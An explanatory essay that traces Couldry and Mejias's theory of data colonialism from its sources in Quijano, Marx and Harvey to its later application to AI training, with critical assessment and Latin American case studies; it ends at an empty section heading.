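# Data colonialism: the theory in Couldry and Mejias's The Costs of Connection

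## Where the theory came from

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that the collection of data from everyday life is a new stage of colonialism, which they call data colonialism. In their account, companies now appropriate human life itself by converting it into data, as European powers once seized land, resources and labour. They also argue that this appropriation prepares the way for a new stage of capitalism, as the earlier seizures did for industrial capitalism. They use "data" narrowly, to mean information that flows from people's lives to systems that collect and process it for profit, such as those behind a fitness tracker or a chat app.

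Couldry is a sociologist of media and culture and an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics. Mejias, a media scholar who is both Mexican and American, is a professor of communication studies at the State University of New York at Oswego. Couldry had earlier written about media and social theory, and Mejias had written about digital networks in *Off the Network* (2013). Neither is a historian of empire, and the historical side of their argument relies on other people's research. They describe their path through theory as eclectic.

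### Colonialism and the rise of industry

Couldry and Mejias date historical colonialism from around 1500, when Spain and Portugal seized territory in the Americas. In a summary for the distributor Combined Academic Publishers, Couldry described it as a grab for land, minerals, farming and the bodies to do the work, to enrich a small part of humanity. The theory depends on a less obvious link between this colonialism and the factories of the nineteenth century.

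Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, side with the historians who reject the view, once held by many Marxists, that slavery and the plantation belonged to an early stage that industrial capitalism left behind. One of these historians, Eric Williams, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* that profits from the "triangular trade" were one of the main sources of capital for the Industrial Revolution. Ships in this trade took goods from Britain to Africa, enslaved Africans to the Americas, and plantation crops back to Britain. Williams wrote that by 1750 almost every trading or manufacturing town in England had some connection with this trade or with direct trade to the colonies.

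Sven Beckert, a historian of cotton, holds that slavery, colonialism and forced labour were at the core of capitalism's history, and that the total control of workers had its first great success on the cotton plantations of the American South. On this account the colonies supplied methods as well as money, and Couldry and Mejias's theory relies on both. In the preface to their book they add that owners who treated people as property had reason to refine their accounting and record-keeping, which makes the plantation more like the modern data business than one might expect.

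Williams's claim is narrower than the one Couldry and Mejias use it to support, that colonialism created the fuel for industrial capitalism's rise. His phrase "one of the main streams" implies that there were others, and economic historians have argued ever since about how much colonial profits contributed. If those profits turn out to have been a modest supplement, Couldry and Mejias's forecast of a second transformation loses much of its precedent. They also concede that the first landgrab came before industrial capitalism, whereas companies began to extract data in a world that capitalism had already shaped for centuries. They decline to name the stage they expect next because they think it is still too new to name reliably.

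### What outlasted colonial rule

Most colonies won formal independence, first in the Americas and then, after the Second World War, in Asia and Africa. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano argued that much of the colonial order survived independence. He called the surviving part "coloniality" in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2007), an essay that had appeared in Spanish well over a decade earlier.

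Race is central to Quijano's account. Earlier conquerors had also thought themselves superior, but he argued that European colonisers claimed their superiority was biological. They sorted the world's population into categories such as "whites", "Indians" and "Negroes", and divided work along the same lines. A person's category largely determined whether they earned a wage, traded independently or lived as a slave or serf. As evidence that this order persists, Quijano said that most exploited people today belong to the groups the colonisers marked out. He presented this as plain to any observer and gave no figures.

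The other part of coloniality concerns knowledge. The colonisers suppressed conquered peoples' ways of producing knowledge, while taking what those peoples knew about mining, agriculture and engineering. Later they taught selected parts of European learning to some of the colonised, and European culture became attractive because it gave access to power. Quijano thought the damage was worst in Latin America, where by his estimate about 65 million people died in less than fifty years, and whole societies lost their own forms of written and visual expression. The high cultures of Asia and the Middle East survived, but in a subordinate position.

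Quijano saw a particular model of knowing behind all this, in which a thinking subject examines an object outside itself. Europeans cast themselves as the subjects and everyone else as only objects to study or rule. The outlook of one part of the world then passed for universal reason. Couldry and Mejias use this part of Quijano's work most, because they see the same claim to universality in the promise that the world can be understood and governed only by collecting as much data as possible.

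Quijano's work belongs to decolonial thought, which newcomers can easily confuse with postcolonial thought. Postcolonial studies grew largely out of literary and historical work on the British and French empires; its best-known text is Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), on how Europeans depicted the East. Decolonial writers, many of them Latin American, start from the conquest of the Americas and treat colonialism and modernity as a single history. They challenge the rationality behind colonial rule as well as the rule itself. The two schools overlap a good deal. Couldry and Mejias explain both in an interlude in the book. They are drawn to decolonial thought because it tries to imagine ways of life for which neither capitalism nor colonialism is the only model.

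### Dispossession, from Marx to Harvey

The economic half of the theory goes back to Marx's account of how capitalism began. Capitalism requires some people who own land, tools and money, and others who own so little that they must sell their labour. Marx argued that these two groups arose mostly through force, as landowners drove peasants off the land and European powers plundered their colonies. He called this "primitive" accumulation, meaning original.

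Marx treated primitive accumulation as a stage with an end. Once workers have no other way to live, an employer seldom needs violence to make them work. Nichols, in *Disaggregating primitive accumulation*, quotes Marx's phrase for what replaces violence, the "silent compulsion of economic relations", and Marx's remark that by the nineteenth century even the memory of the farm labourer's link to common land had vanished.

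The geographer David Harvey disputed that the stage had ended. *The ‘New’ Imperialism* (Harvey, 2004) begins with a tendency he calls overaccumulation, in which surpluses of capital and labour build up side by side, as unsold goods, idle plant and unemployment, and nobody can find a profitable way to combine them. Investors and governments can delay the problem by putting the surplus into projects that take many years to pay off, such as railways or schools, or by sending it abroad to open new markets and places of production. But the new places eventually produce surpluses of their own, as Japan and Germany did after the United States helped rebuild them.

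Harvey argued that such remedies had failed to cure chronic overaccumulation since the 1970s, and that attempts to "accumulate by dispossession" had risen as a result. In normal accumulation, a firm hires workers, sells what they make and reinvests the profit. In dispossession, someone takes what other people already have, through violence, fraud or a change in the law. Marx had placed this kind of taking at the start of capitalism, and Harvey treated it as a recurring part of the system. His change matters for data because it means that a takeover in the present, in a rich country with a functioning market, can count as the same sort of event as the loss of the commons.

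### A metaphor, and then a literal claim

In *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession* (2016), the geographers Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi asked how a trivial record of someone's day becomes something firms can sell. They pointed out that a single Instagram photograph of a meal is worth almost nothing until a firm links it to the same user's earlier data and to the data of many other users. The firm needs rights over the data to make those links, and it gets them from the rarely read licence agreement that appears when a person installs an application. The user receives a service but loses control of the record. The firm can then predict how groups of consumers will behave and sell access to them.

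Harvey had written that owners of idle capital look for assets they can get for little or nothing and then use profitably. Thatcher and colleagues saw personal data as an asset of this kind. The sums were already large when they wrote, and they cite 2011 revenues of $1.1 billion for Acxiom alone, a company that sells consumer data. Capital could expand without new territory by moving into parts of daily life that no one had previously measured, such as dinner or the search for a partner.

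Thatcher and colleagues chose the word "colonialism" in response to the image of the internet as a frontier. Enthusiasts had long described the internet as open to pioneers, and business consultants had extended the image to "big data". In 1993 Howard Rheingold, an early writer on online communities, even reported with pleasure that his virtual communities had colonised him. Thatcher and colleagues instead described everyday life as the territory and firms as the colonisers. They offered data colonialism as one metaphor among others, useful because it draws attention to the unequal power between users and firms. They also said that they wrote from a Western perspective, mainly about Silicon Valley and its imitators.

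Couldry and Mejias did not coin the term, although many people say they did. The journalist Karen Hao, in a line Stanford University Press uses to promote *The Costs of Connection*, counted the book among the texts that "first proposed" data colonialism. The publisher of their later book for general readers, *Data Grab* (2024), calls them founders of the concept. Couldry is more exact in LSE's *Are we giving away too much online?* (2024), where he says that they "weren't the first people to come up with this term" but were the first to see more in it than a metaphor. The dates narrowly support him on the term. Portland State University's repository dates the paper by Thatcher and colleagues to 30 December 2015, and Couldry and Mejias began their own work the following month.

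Related phrases are older still. Lilly Irani and colleagues wrote about "postcolonial computing" in 2010, Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring about computing's "colonial impulse" in 2012, and Roberto Casati about "digital colonialism" in 2013.

Couldry and Mejias added the claim that data colonialism is literally colonialism. "There is nothing metaphorical about the new era of coloniality", they write in the preface. They insist on this partly because of a warning from Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who object when people use "colonisation" as a loose name for any kind of oppression. If every app user is metaphorically a colonial subject, the word no longer helps us understand power, and using it this way slights the people who lived under colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias accept the warning and conclude that they must use the term literally.

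Couldry and Mejias use "colonialism" literally, defining it by its function, which is to acquire resources on a large scale and extract economic value from them. Under this definition, the methods, intensity and setting can all change. They expressly deny that data extraction is a new slavery, and they set aside any detailed comparison with what the historical colonisers did. The literal claim therefore depends on accepting their definition. Readers who think colonialism requires conquest and foreign rule will still see a metaphor, whatever else they learn about data. Couldry himself is slightly inconsistent on this point, since in the LSE interview he also calls the landgrab of 1500 "a good analogy" for the scale of what is happening now.

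Taking the word "colonialism" literally also changes the explanation for the capture of data. Thatcher and colleagues, following Harvey, attribute it to the needs of capital. Couldry and Mejias consider that explanation incomplete, because dispossession on this scale was central to colonialism before it became a technique of capitalism. If they are right, the capture of data gives surplus money another outlet and could also lay the foundation for a new economic order.

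### From conference paper to popular book

Couldry and Mejias started work in January 2016 and first presented their ideas in July 2017, at a conference of media researchers in Colombia. They first set out the theory in full in the article *Data colonialism*, which the journal *Television & New Media* published online in 2018 and in print in 2019, in a special issue on big data from the South. In June 2019 they turned to regulation in *Making data colonialism liveable*. *The Costs of Connection* followed in August and introduced most of the vocabulary that later writers use or dispute, including "data relations" for the everyday dealings that let companies extract data, and the "social quantification sector" for the industries that extract it.

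In their 2021 survey, Couldry and Mejias placed themselves among a number of scholars who were applying ideas about colonialism to technology. Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" concerns the power of American technology companies in the Global South, particularly southern Africa. Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" concerns data practices in humanitarian aid, for instance to refugees. Both tie the colonial element to places with a colonial past. Couldry and Mejias argue more broadly that data extraction is itself colonial and can happen wherever people live, including London and Shanghai, even if it does the most harm where it meets the legacy of historical colonialism.

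*Data Grab* came out on 8 February 2024, with Mejias named before Couldry. Its copyright page gives 2024, though some writers date it to 2023. In *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025), they applied the theory to developments inside the United States government.

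## How data extraction is said to be colonial

Couldry and Mejias hold that colonialism is the large-scale acquisition of resources for economic value, so they need to show what the new resource is and how companies acquire it. Their answer starts with their narrow definition of data.

### What counts as data

In the preface to *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias explain their definition of data using the example of a shopping list. A list typed into Google Keep, a note-taking app, is data in their sense because it sits on a company's system and the company can profit from it, whereas the same list on paper is not. The clearest case is when algorithms go through all Keep users' lists to identify what people are listing.

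Even if the items on the list never change, it matters where the list goes and who gains from it. Couldry and Mejias say that data "abstracts" life by converting it into information that computers can store and process, and "appropriates" life by converting it into value for someone else.

If data is by definition on its way to someone else's profit, as this definition has it, a village's survey of its own wells is not data, and the claim that data appropriates life cannot be false. Three months after the book appeared, Mejias and Couldry (2019) used a looser definition in *Datafication*, in which the value people get from data can include state control, culture and civic empowerment as well as money. In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry add that there are many good reasons to collect data, and that they object to collecting it purely for profit and without public control. The narrow definition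 is best read as a way of picking out the commercial arrangement they object to.

### Four features of colonialism

Couldry and Mejias identify four features of historical colonialism and argue that all four persist in data colonialism. *Colonised by data* (Pirogan, 2019), a report on a lecture Couldry gave in November 2018, gives the modern counterpart of each.

| Feature | Historical colonialism | Data colonialism |
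|---|---|---|
| Appropriation of resources | Land, minerals and the bodies to work them | Human life, in the form of data |
| Unequal social relations | Subjection to a colonial power | Data relations, which companies design to yield as much data as possible |
| Unequal distribution of benefits | Wealth builds up in the colonising countries | Wealth builds up in a few corporations |
| Justifying ideologies | Christian salvation, civilisation, progress | Connection, convenience, progress |

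The concentration of wealth is the easiest of these to document, although Mejias and Couldry's figures are not always well chosen. In *Data Grab*, they point out that Apple's stock market value, then $2.9 trillion, exceeded the total value of any country's stock market except those of the United States and Japan. But Apple earns most of its money by selling devices, so its value is a poor guide to what companies gain from data. They also observe that about one in three people lived under colonial rule as late as 1945, and that about one in three now has a Facebook account. This compares only reach, and they concede that the effects are obviously different.

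A sceptic could find the same four features in a Victorian coal mine, whose owner took a resource, commanded the workers, kept most of the gains and had a philosophy to justify it. Couldry and Mejias therefore rely mainly on scale to call data extraction colonial. They argue that the resources open to exploitation have expanded this much only once before, when colonialism began in the late fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. This is the strongest part of their case, because a coal mine did not open up a whole new category of resource. But it depends on accepting that "human life" is one resource, comparable in size to a continent, and nobody has a way to measure that.

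*Data Grab* extends the list to six similarities, adding that both colonialisms build a lasting social order around the original seizure, that states and companies carry them out jointly, and that they damage the physical environment. On environmental damage, Mejias and Couldry cite the energy and water that data centres use and the mining that electronics depend on.

### How data comes to seem free

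Spanish and British colonisers often treated inhabited land as though it were there for the taking. Couldry and Mejias think people in business now talk about data in the same way, and they look closely at the metaphors these people use.

The best-known metaphor for data is "the new oil". Unlike oil, which exists before anyone drills for it, data about a person's friendships does not exist until somebody builds a system that records them in a form computers can count. Couldry and Mejias object that the metaphor makes data look like a natural deposit, so that nobody asks whether the system should have been built. Another common metaphor, "exhaust", suggests that data is a waste product of what people do online. In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry describe a new social contract based on this metaphor. Its reasoning is that people should hand over their exhaust for nothing because only large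 companies have the computers to refine it, and human progress depends on their doing so.

In January 2019, a day after receiving a $57 million fine over its privacy practices, Google said that data was more like sunlight than oil. Couldry and Mejias take this as an attempt to present data as inexhaustible and ownerless. Google had a point, and they accept part of it in their later book. Economists call data a non-rival good because any number of people can use the same data set without using it up. A farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, but people can still walk to work after their route is recorded in a database. If data extraction is dispossession, it must deprive people of something other than the data, and Couldry and Mejias try to identify that loss in their argument about autonomy.

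The legal version of "just there" is *terra nullius*, Latin for land belonging to nobody, a doctrine under which colonisers could claim territory despite the people living on it. Couldry and Mejias credit the legal scholar Julie Cohen with applying the idea to data. They extend it using the work of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who was nostalgic for the colonial order. Schmitt accepted that the conquests were not legal under existing rules, but argued that they created a new legal order by force. He thought Europe's superior scientific knowledge justified them, so that even a map could give the coloniser title to unknown land. He called this kind of title "effective occupation". Couldry and Mejias see a similar pattern in data companies, which gather data first, defend their right to what they hold, and appeal to the superior knowledge that big data will bring.

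The parallel with Schmitt is weaker on law than on ideology. European data protection law requires a company to have a lawful basis before it collects personal data, so data collection there is not quite lawless. But consent is one lawful basis, and Couldry and Mejias have little faith in it.

Couldry and Mejias compare this to the *Requerimiento*, or "Demand", a Spanish document of 1513. Conquistadors read it aloud in Spanish to people in the Americas who did not speak the language. It required them to submit to the Church and the Crown, and threatened them with war and slavery if they refused. According to Mejias and Couldry, some listeners were tied to trees to make them stay for the reading. When a chief of the Cenú people had the text explained to him, he replied that the Pope must be drunk to give away land that was not his, and the king mad to accept it.

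Mejias and Couldry compare this with an early version of the terms for Google's Chrome browser, in which the user gave Google a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free, and non-exclusive license" to content they posted through its services. They acknowledge that Google will not enslave anyone and that refusing Chrome does not mean extermination. Their point is that both texts use language the other party cannot follow to make a taking look like an agreement. The comparison works for that purpose, but Chrome's terms are an odd example because the quoted clause covers what users post, while most of the theory concerns records that companies make of people's behaviour.

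### Data relations and the routes of extraction

A person who clicks "I accept" enters what Couldry and Mejias call data relations. They use the term for relations between people and institutions, not links between pieces of data. These relations let companies extract data and turn it into value, and they depend on habit. Mejias and Couldry explain that an app can collect data about taxi rides or conversations only after people have got used to hailing taxis and talking to friends through the app.

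In their 2018 article, Couldry and Mejias identified three routes by which companies draw human life into these relations: platforms, data-driven logistics and self-tracking.

Platforms such as Facebook are the most familiar means of data extraction. They give people a place to socialise, and because that place is software, its owner can record what happens there and decide which actions are possible. Facebook has also put data-gathering links in other companies' sites and apps, which lets it track people there too.

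Logistics is the management of goods and information as they move through a supply chain. Decades before social media, businesses used databases to co-ordinate production across several continents with continuous flows of data. Couldry and Mejias think the extractive principle developed in logistics, and that internet-connected devices now carry it into people's homes, where a company can keep collecting data about a product after someone has bought it. They quote IBM's prediction that such devices will "liquify whole industries", as financial markets do with currencies.

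Logistics is important to the argument because it suggests that data extraction is a general business practice, not one confined to a few social media companies. But the idea of appropriating "human life" applies less clearly to logistics. Mejias and Couldry acknowledge that commerce generates more data than tracking people does, and much of that data must concern objects such as containers and spare parts. The theory fits data about a warehouse worker's movements far better than data about the boxes in the warehouse.

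The remaining route is self-tracking, in which people monitor themselves. The preface describes how the novelist Sally Rooney, who kept fainting because she forgot to drink water, installed an app called Water Minder to remind her. She wrote that she had "contracted out one of the essential functions of my body" to software. Rooney chose to do this, but other people accept monitoring because their work depends on it. In the lecture that Pirogan reports, Couldry said that people looking for work are more likely to accept surveillance than those in higher-status jobs.

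### The social quantification sector and the Cloud Empire

Couldry and Mejias divide the social quantification sector, the industries that build and run all this, into four groups:

- makers of devices, including Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, and less famous manufacturers of internet-connected fridges, heating systems and cars;
- builders of the platforms and tools people use online, such as Google, Facebook, Alibaba, Baidu and WeChat;
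- data brokers and processors, which combine, analyse and sell data, such as Acxiom, Equifax, Palantir and the Chinese firm TalkingData;
- organisations that need data from social life to function at all, whether to tailor a service, like Netflix and Spotify, or to match buyers with sellers, like Airbnb, Uber and Didi.

Couldry and Mejias count a very broad range of companies as part of data extraction, from a maker of fridges with Wi-Fi chips to a company whose whole business is selling consumer profiles. They want the category to be broad because they think a critique aimed at a few rogue companies would leave the rest of the system intact. But this breadth makes it hard to say which companies are the colonisers and which merely use what the colonisers provide.

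The sector has two centres of power, the United States and China. Mejias and Couldry describe a "war for the social resources of the world" between them, fought with e-commerce, facial recognition and chip manufacturing, among other things. Relations between companies and the state are especially close in China, where the government adopted a policy in 2015 to bring the internet into every area of the economy. The geography differs from that of 1500. European countries ran the earlier empires, but in this one their citizens supply raw material, and China, which suffered under those empires, is one of the leading powers.

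Businesses outside the sector increasingly rely on data from their own operations and on the sector's help with advertising. Couldry and Mejias call the wider result the Cloud Empire. They mean both a way of organising business and a vision of it, in which data extraction reaches every area of life and people no longer notice it as extraction. In the second chapter, they describe how apps and devices turn people's lives into data, and how companies then analyse that data and sell people's lives back to them as commodities.

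Couldry and Mejias have much better evidence for the social quantification sector than for the Cloud Empire. The sector's companies, products and contracts exist, but the claim that a single order will absorb every part of social life is a prediction. They call this order "emerging" and say the changes are still at an early stage, although elsewhere they write as though it had already arrived.

### From labour-power to data

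To connect this with capitalism, Couldry and Mejias return to Marx. People have always worked, but Marx argued that industrial capitalism turned their capacity to work, which he called labour-power, into something they could sell. This required a kind of abstraction. Weaving and digging coal are very different, but an employer can buy an hour of either without caring much who does it.

Couldry and Mejias argue that something similar is now happening to life outside work. A friendship or a night's sleep has no price, but a record of it in a standard format can have one, because a company can combine it with millions of other records and sell what it learns. On their reading of Marx, the most fundamental thing about turning life into data is the commodity's power to make life processes into "things" with value.

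Many Marxist writers on digital media argue that people who use social media are doing unpaid labour, since they produce the data that companies sell. Couldry and Mejias disagree. In a note to the preface, they concede that Marx sometimes used "labour" broadly enough to cover almost any human activity. But they think that calling a chat with a friend labour hides companies' new ability to profit from activities that nobody involved regards as productive. They prefer to compare human life to seed and manure, which were once just part of the cycle between farmers and their land. Marx described how these became inputs to capitalist production, and in their view human life is becoming an input in the same way.

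The comparison with manure is closer than the one with labour-power. Workers own their labour-power and sell it for a wage, whereas a person who is tracked sells nothing. The company makes the record and uses or sells it, and the person gets at most a free service. This helps Couldry and Mejias's case in one way, because it makes data extraction look more like taking than like employment. But it doesn't establish how much of a company's profit comes from the data and how much from its software, engineers or market power.

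Couldry and Mejias predict that data relations will become as natural to people as labour relations are, and that the two together will support the social order on which capitalism depends. The historical parallel supports this prediction less than they suggest, because landless workers could not refuse labour relations, whereas most people can still refuse most apps without going hungry. The prediction is most plausible where people are losing that choice, as when a driver can find passengers only through Uber.

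### Public knowledge and the self

Couldry and Mejias allege two deeper harms, one to what a society knows about itself and one to the individual.

The harm to public knowledge comes from what Couldry and Mejias call social caching, in which companies capture personal data and store it to profit from later. In the lecture Pirogan reports, Couldry contrasted this with the public statistics that governments began to collect in the nineteenth century, partly in response to the horrors of early industry. Public money paid for those statistics, and reformers could use or dispute them. Insurers held private knowledge about the population, but people could challenge them in court, as African Americans did in the United States. A company's profile of a neighbourhood is much harder to contest, because the company owns it and outsiders often cannot find out how it was made.

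This knowledge affects how institutions treat people. Couldry's example was credit, where a score based on past behaviour replaces an older reason for lending to the poor on easier terms. He feared that officials who rely on such scores would lose the habit of listening to what people say about their own lives. The secrecy and the scoring are well documented, but the larger claim that private knowledge is replacing public knowledge is less certain, since governments still run censuses and publish unemployment figures. Couldry said he did not want to idealise past governments. That caution is especially important in a theory based on colonialism because, as Mejias and Couldry note, colonial administrations also used information technology to watch and manage the people they ruled.

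Couldry and Mejias believe data extraction harms individual autonomy even when nobody misuses the data. Surveillance has a well-known chilling effect, because people behave differently when they know that someone might use a record against them. Couldry and Mejias think continuous tracking does worse harm by damaging the "minimal integrity of the self". To be free, they argue, a person must first be a self, with some space that outside powers do not occupy. They connect this idea with Hegel's definition of freedom as "the freedom to be with oneself in the other". They hold that people become individuals only through relations with others, but that a person whose body and habits are permanently connected to a company's monitoring system is never simply with themselves, even when alone. If that is right, consent cannot repair the damage, because tracking wears away the self that would have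 to consent.

This argument is philosophical and does not rest on measurements of what tracking does to people. It also has to account for cases in which tracking seems to make someone freer, such as a person with diabetes who may be able to travel or live alone for the first time because of a glucose monitor. Couldry and Mejias could reply that such a person is harmed only if a company uses the readings for its own ends, which would fit their remark in *Data Grab* that they are not against data as such. But then the harm depends on who controls the monitoring. Their 2019 article on regulation makes the stronger claim that the continuous collection of data is itself the problem, which makes the glucose monitor hard to excuse.

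## How the theory was applied to AI

When Couldry and Mejias developed their theory, the main public worry about data was tracking. AI was secondary in their argument, as a way to profit from data that companies had already taken. In the publisher's chapter summaries, *Table of Contents for The Costs of Connection*, AI algorithms "pore over the data" only after apps, platforms and smart devices have captured it.

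Couldry gave AI a larger role in Alves and Morato's *Interview with Nick Couldry*, where he said businesses wanted to turn everything into data, "and increasingly into fuel for AI's predictive machines". The comparison to fuel implies that building more AI requires more data.

### AI as a reason to take more

Mejias and Couldry wrote *Data Grab* between June 2022 and June 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through. In the introduction, they say that the biggest problem until recently was surveillance for marketing and profiling, and that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, had added another. They argue that a society's whole culture becomes raw material for these systems, because imitating Jane Austen or the musician Fela Kuti requires analysing many other writers and singers too, and perhaps the videos and voice messages of people who are not artists.

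Mejias and Couldry's main example is MusicLM, a Google program that composes melodies from written descriptions. Google trained it on 280,000 hours of music. They think it unlikely that Google paid to license all of this, and they suspect that it delayed the program's release for fear of lawsuits, but both points are inferences. They have better evidence in Google's privacy policy, which the company changed in July 2023 to say that it could use publicly available information to train its AI models. Google made this change without asking the people who had posted the information.

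*Data Grab* also treats AI as a justification for taking data. The belief that AI is smarter than humans is one of the book's "civilising narratives", which Mejias and Couldry compare with the missionary stories that colonisers told about themselves. In 2024 they explained the reasoning behind this narrative to Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books: the more data people surrender, the smarter AI becomes, and the more of their problems it can solve.

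In a lecture in Bremen, *AI as knowledge capture and colonial landgrab*, Couldry (2023) called AI the latest in a long series of colonial landgrabs. He argued that it treats "the whole world of human communicative production" as its data territory, well beyond the social life that platforms capture. He added that AI businesses want to bring knowledge itself under corporate control, and gave education as an example.

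Applying the theory to AI stretched the idea of a data territory to cover "all human communication". Asked about the term in *Q&A with Ulises A. Mejias, co-author of Data Grab* (Prithwi, 2025), Mejias described platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, which have boundaries and rules and which people enter by accepting terms of service. Nobody enters "all human communication" this way, and a poet who died before the internet never accepted any terms. The wider meaning suits AI training better, but it leaves out the moment when a person agrees to something, which was important to the original theory.

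Couldry and Mejias went back to *terra nullius* to describe this kind of taking, in which nobody agrees to anything. In a 2024 opinion piece for Truthout, *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them*, they called it the Doctrine of Discovery and compared it with the way companies treat what people put online. They cited OpenAI's statement to legislators that it could not build the leading models without copyrighted work. But they thought copyright was too narrow a way to see the problem, because the lawsuits then under way were about novelists, artists and newspapers, and no high-profile case dealt with ordinary people's emails, photos and videos.

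By October 2025 Couldry was also concerned with what people type into AI systems. Bruns (2025), in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a keynote in which Couldry called AI the corporate capture of the human mind itself. Someone who asks a chatbot a question, rephrases it and corrects the answer supplies more training data, and a personalised assistant could take in the records of a whole life. Couldry granted that language models are useful in some contexts. The argument about prompts holds only where companies train on them, and many let customers, especially businesses, opt out.

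### The case of December 2026

By 2026 many people were describing AI in terms of empire. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, Quinn Slobodian listed five recent books that do so, including Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. In May, Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" about the AI industry in an encyclical. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (1 December 2026), which was partly a reply to Slobodian's criticism, Couldry and Mejias argued that "colonialism" is the most accurate word available.

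Couldry and Mejias reduce colonialism to two principles: the drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of "extractive elites", and the mindset that justifies the seizure. They point out that AI companies treat almost everything artists, designers, filmmakers, musicians and writers have made as free to take for training large language models, and that the companies' infrastructure uses a great deal of land and natural resources. They say there is a prima facie case for calling appropriation on this scale colonial.

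This is a simpler test than the four features of 2019 or the six similarities of *Data Grab*. It no longer requires unequal social relations between the company and the people it takes from. That makes AI training easier to include, since a company can copy a novel without any dealings with the novelist. But it is also harder to say which global industries would fail a simpler test.

The inclusion of land and resources is a bigger change. In the 2024 piece for Truthout, Couldry and Mejias said that data colonialism was based "not on the extraction of natural resources or labor" but on the appropriation of human life through data. Mejias told Prithwi much the same in October 2025. *Data Grab* treated the energy and water that data centres use as damage that data colonialism causes, whereas the 2026 article includes them in what the companies take. One way to reconcile these statements is Mejias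 and Couldry's claim in *Data Grab* that the new colonialism compounds the old one. An AI company could then be extracting data in the new way and water in the old way. If so, the water is evidence that historical colonialism continues, but it doesn't help to show that taking data is colonial.

### Algorithmic coloniality and AI colonialism

Other writers had applied the theory to AI before Couldry and Mejias did so at length. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, proposed the term "algorithmic coloniality" to build on data colonialism. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Png at Oxford, so the argument came partly from inside the industry. Like Quijano, they were interested in the patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule, and they looked for these patterns at five "sites":

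- algorithmic decision systems, such as predictive policing in New Delhi;
- ghost work, the poorly paid and mostly unseen labelling of data that AI systems learn from;
- beta-testing, when organisations try out unfinished systems on people with little legal protection;
- national policies and AI governance, where richer countries have the most say over the rules;
- international development, where AI's promoters present it as a solution to poor countries' problems.

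Their main example of beta-testing is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy. They say it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and intended to use them later in American and British elections. The timing fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted after the 2016 American election for which the company became notorious.

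Mohamed and colleagues accept that ghost work such as data labelling brings income and flexible hours to places that need them. But the pay is very low, and companies give little thought to working conditions. Many of these workers live in formerly colonised countries, which Mohamed and colleagues see as a legacy of colonialism. Location alone is weak evidence of this, since companies look for cheap labour wherever they can find it, but the paper also cites research that traces present inequality to colonial activity.

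In "Decolonial AI" (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac wanted to reform AI practice, and addressed much of their advice to the people who build the systems. They asked researchers to adopt a "critical technical practice", questioning the assumptions and power relations in a system while building it rather than in a separate ethics review afterwards. They also wanted developers to learn from the people they usually set out to teach, and to help renew political communities. They wrote before the generative AI boom, and were more concerned with who gets hurt by AI than with whose work goes into it.

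*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) separates "AI colonialism" from data colonialism. The two overlap because AI uses the data that companies extract, but AI colonialism also covers injustices that arise from developing and using AI systems. For instance, if an airport gate fails to recognise a Black traveller's face, that could count as AI colonialism whatever happens to the traveller's data. Couldry sees AI as the latest landgrab within data colonialism, whereas Mollema sees data extraction as one of the things that serve AI colonialism.

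Mollema gives political, ecological and epistemic reasons for decolonising AI. The political reason is that AI strengthens digital capitalism. The ecological reason is that the mines and data centres it depends on do harm mostly in the Global South, while the Global North gets most of the economic benefit. The epistemic reason is that AI presents Western knowledge as universal. Mollema's remedy is "disenclosure", a term from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe for removing the barriers that colonial rule put up between people.

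Mollema has less faith in technical reform than Mohamed and colleagues do, and regards bias correction as a distraction from a social problem. Mollema overstates part of the argument by saying that AI inevitably reproduces the hateful content of the past. Developers can train a model to refuse to produce such content, even if subtler prejudices remain.

### Tierra Común

Mejias told Prithwi that he and Couldry had set out to build a "meta-theory" and hoped that researchers who knew particular places would test it there. Some of that work came from Tierra Común, a mainly Latin American network of researchers and activists that the two founded with the Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte in June 2020. *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), written by members and allies of the network, combines five chapters of theory with nine "stories of resistance".

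One story, by Kainen Bell, is about facial recognition in the Brazilian city of Recife. In 2021 the mayor proposed installing 108 digital clocks that would show advertisements, provide free Wi-Fi and carry cameras capable of facial recognition. A private company would run them for 20 years and have access to all the data. Twenty-five organisations signed a letter against the cameras and started a campaign called "No Camera in my Face!". The city still awarded the contract in June 2022, for 102 million reais (about $19 million), but the mayor now said the company would not collect the data or control the cameras, and the cameras would stay off until there were rules for their use.

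Bell calls the project data colonialism because the city could watch residents against their will and a company could profit from their data. The campaigners also feared that the system would misidentify Black and transgender people and that the police would act on its mistakes. Bell reports that 90.5% of the 151 people arrested through facial recognition in Rio de Janeiro and Bahia in 2019 were Afro-Brazilian. Most people in Bahia are Black or of mixed race, so the figure would be more informative if we also knew the racial make-up of the crowds the cameras scanned. A wrongful arrest does the same harm whether or not anyone sells the data, so the case fits Quijano's account of racial hierarchy, or Mollema's AI colonialism, better than it fits a theory about appropriating data for profit.

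Another story bears on Couldry and Mejias's later point about infrastructure. Pamela Ramírez describes how residents of Cerrillos, in drought-stricken central Chile, fought a Google data centre planned before the boom in generative AI. Google declared that the centre's cooling system would use 169 litres of water a second. The campaigners put the yearly total at 7.2 billion litres, but Google's figure works out to about 5.3 billion, still a huge amount for a district of some 85,000 people. After three years the residents dropped their court case, and Google agreed to use a cooling system that used less water and to store its diesel safely. They had forced one of the world's richest companies to bargain over water and diesel, but Ramírez says they did not raise the question of what data the centre would hold.

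### Venezuelan data workers

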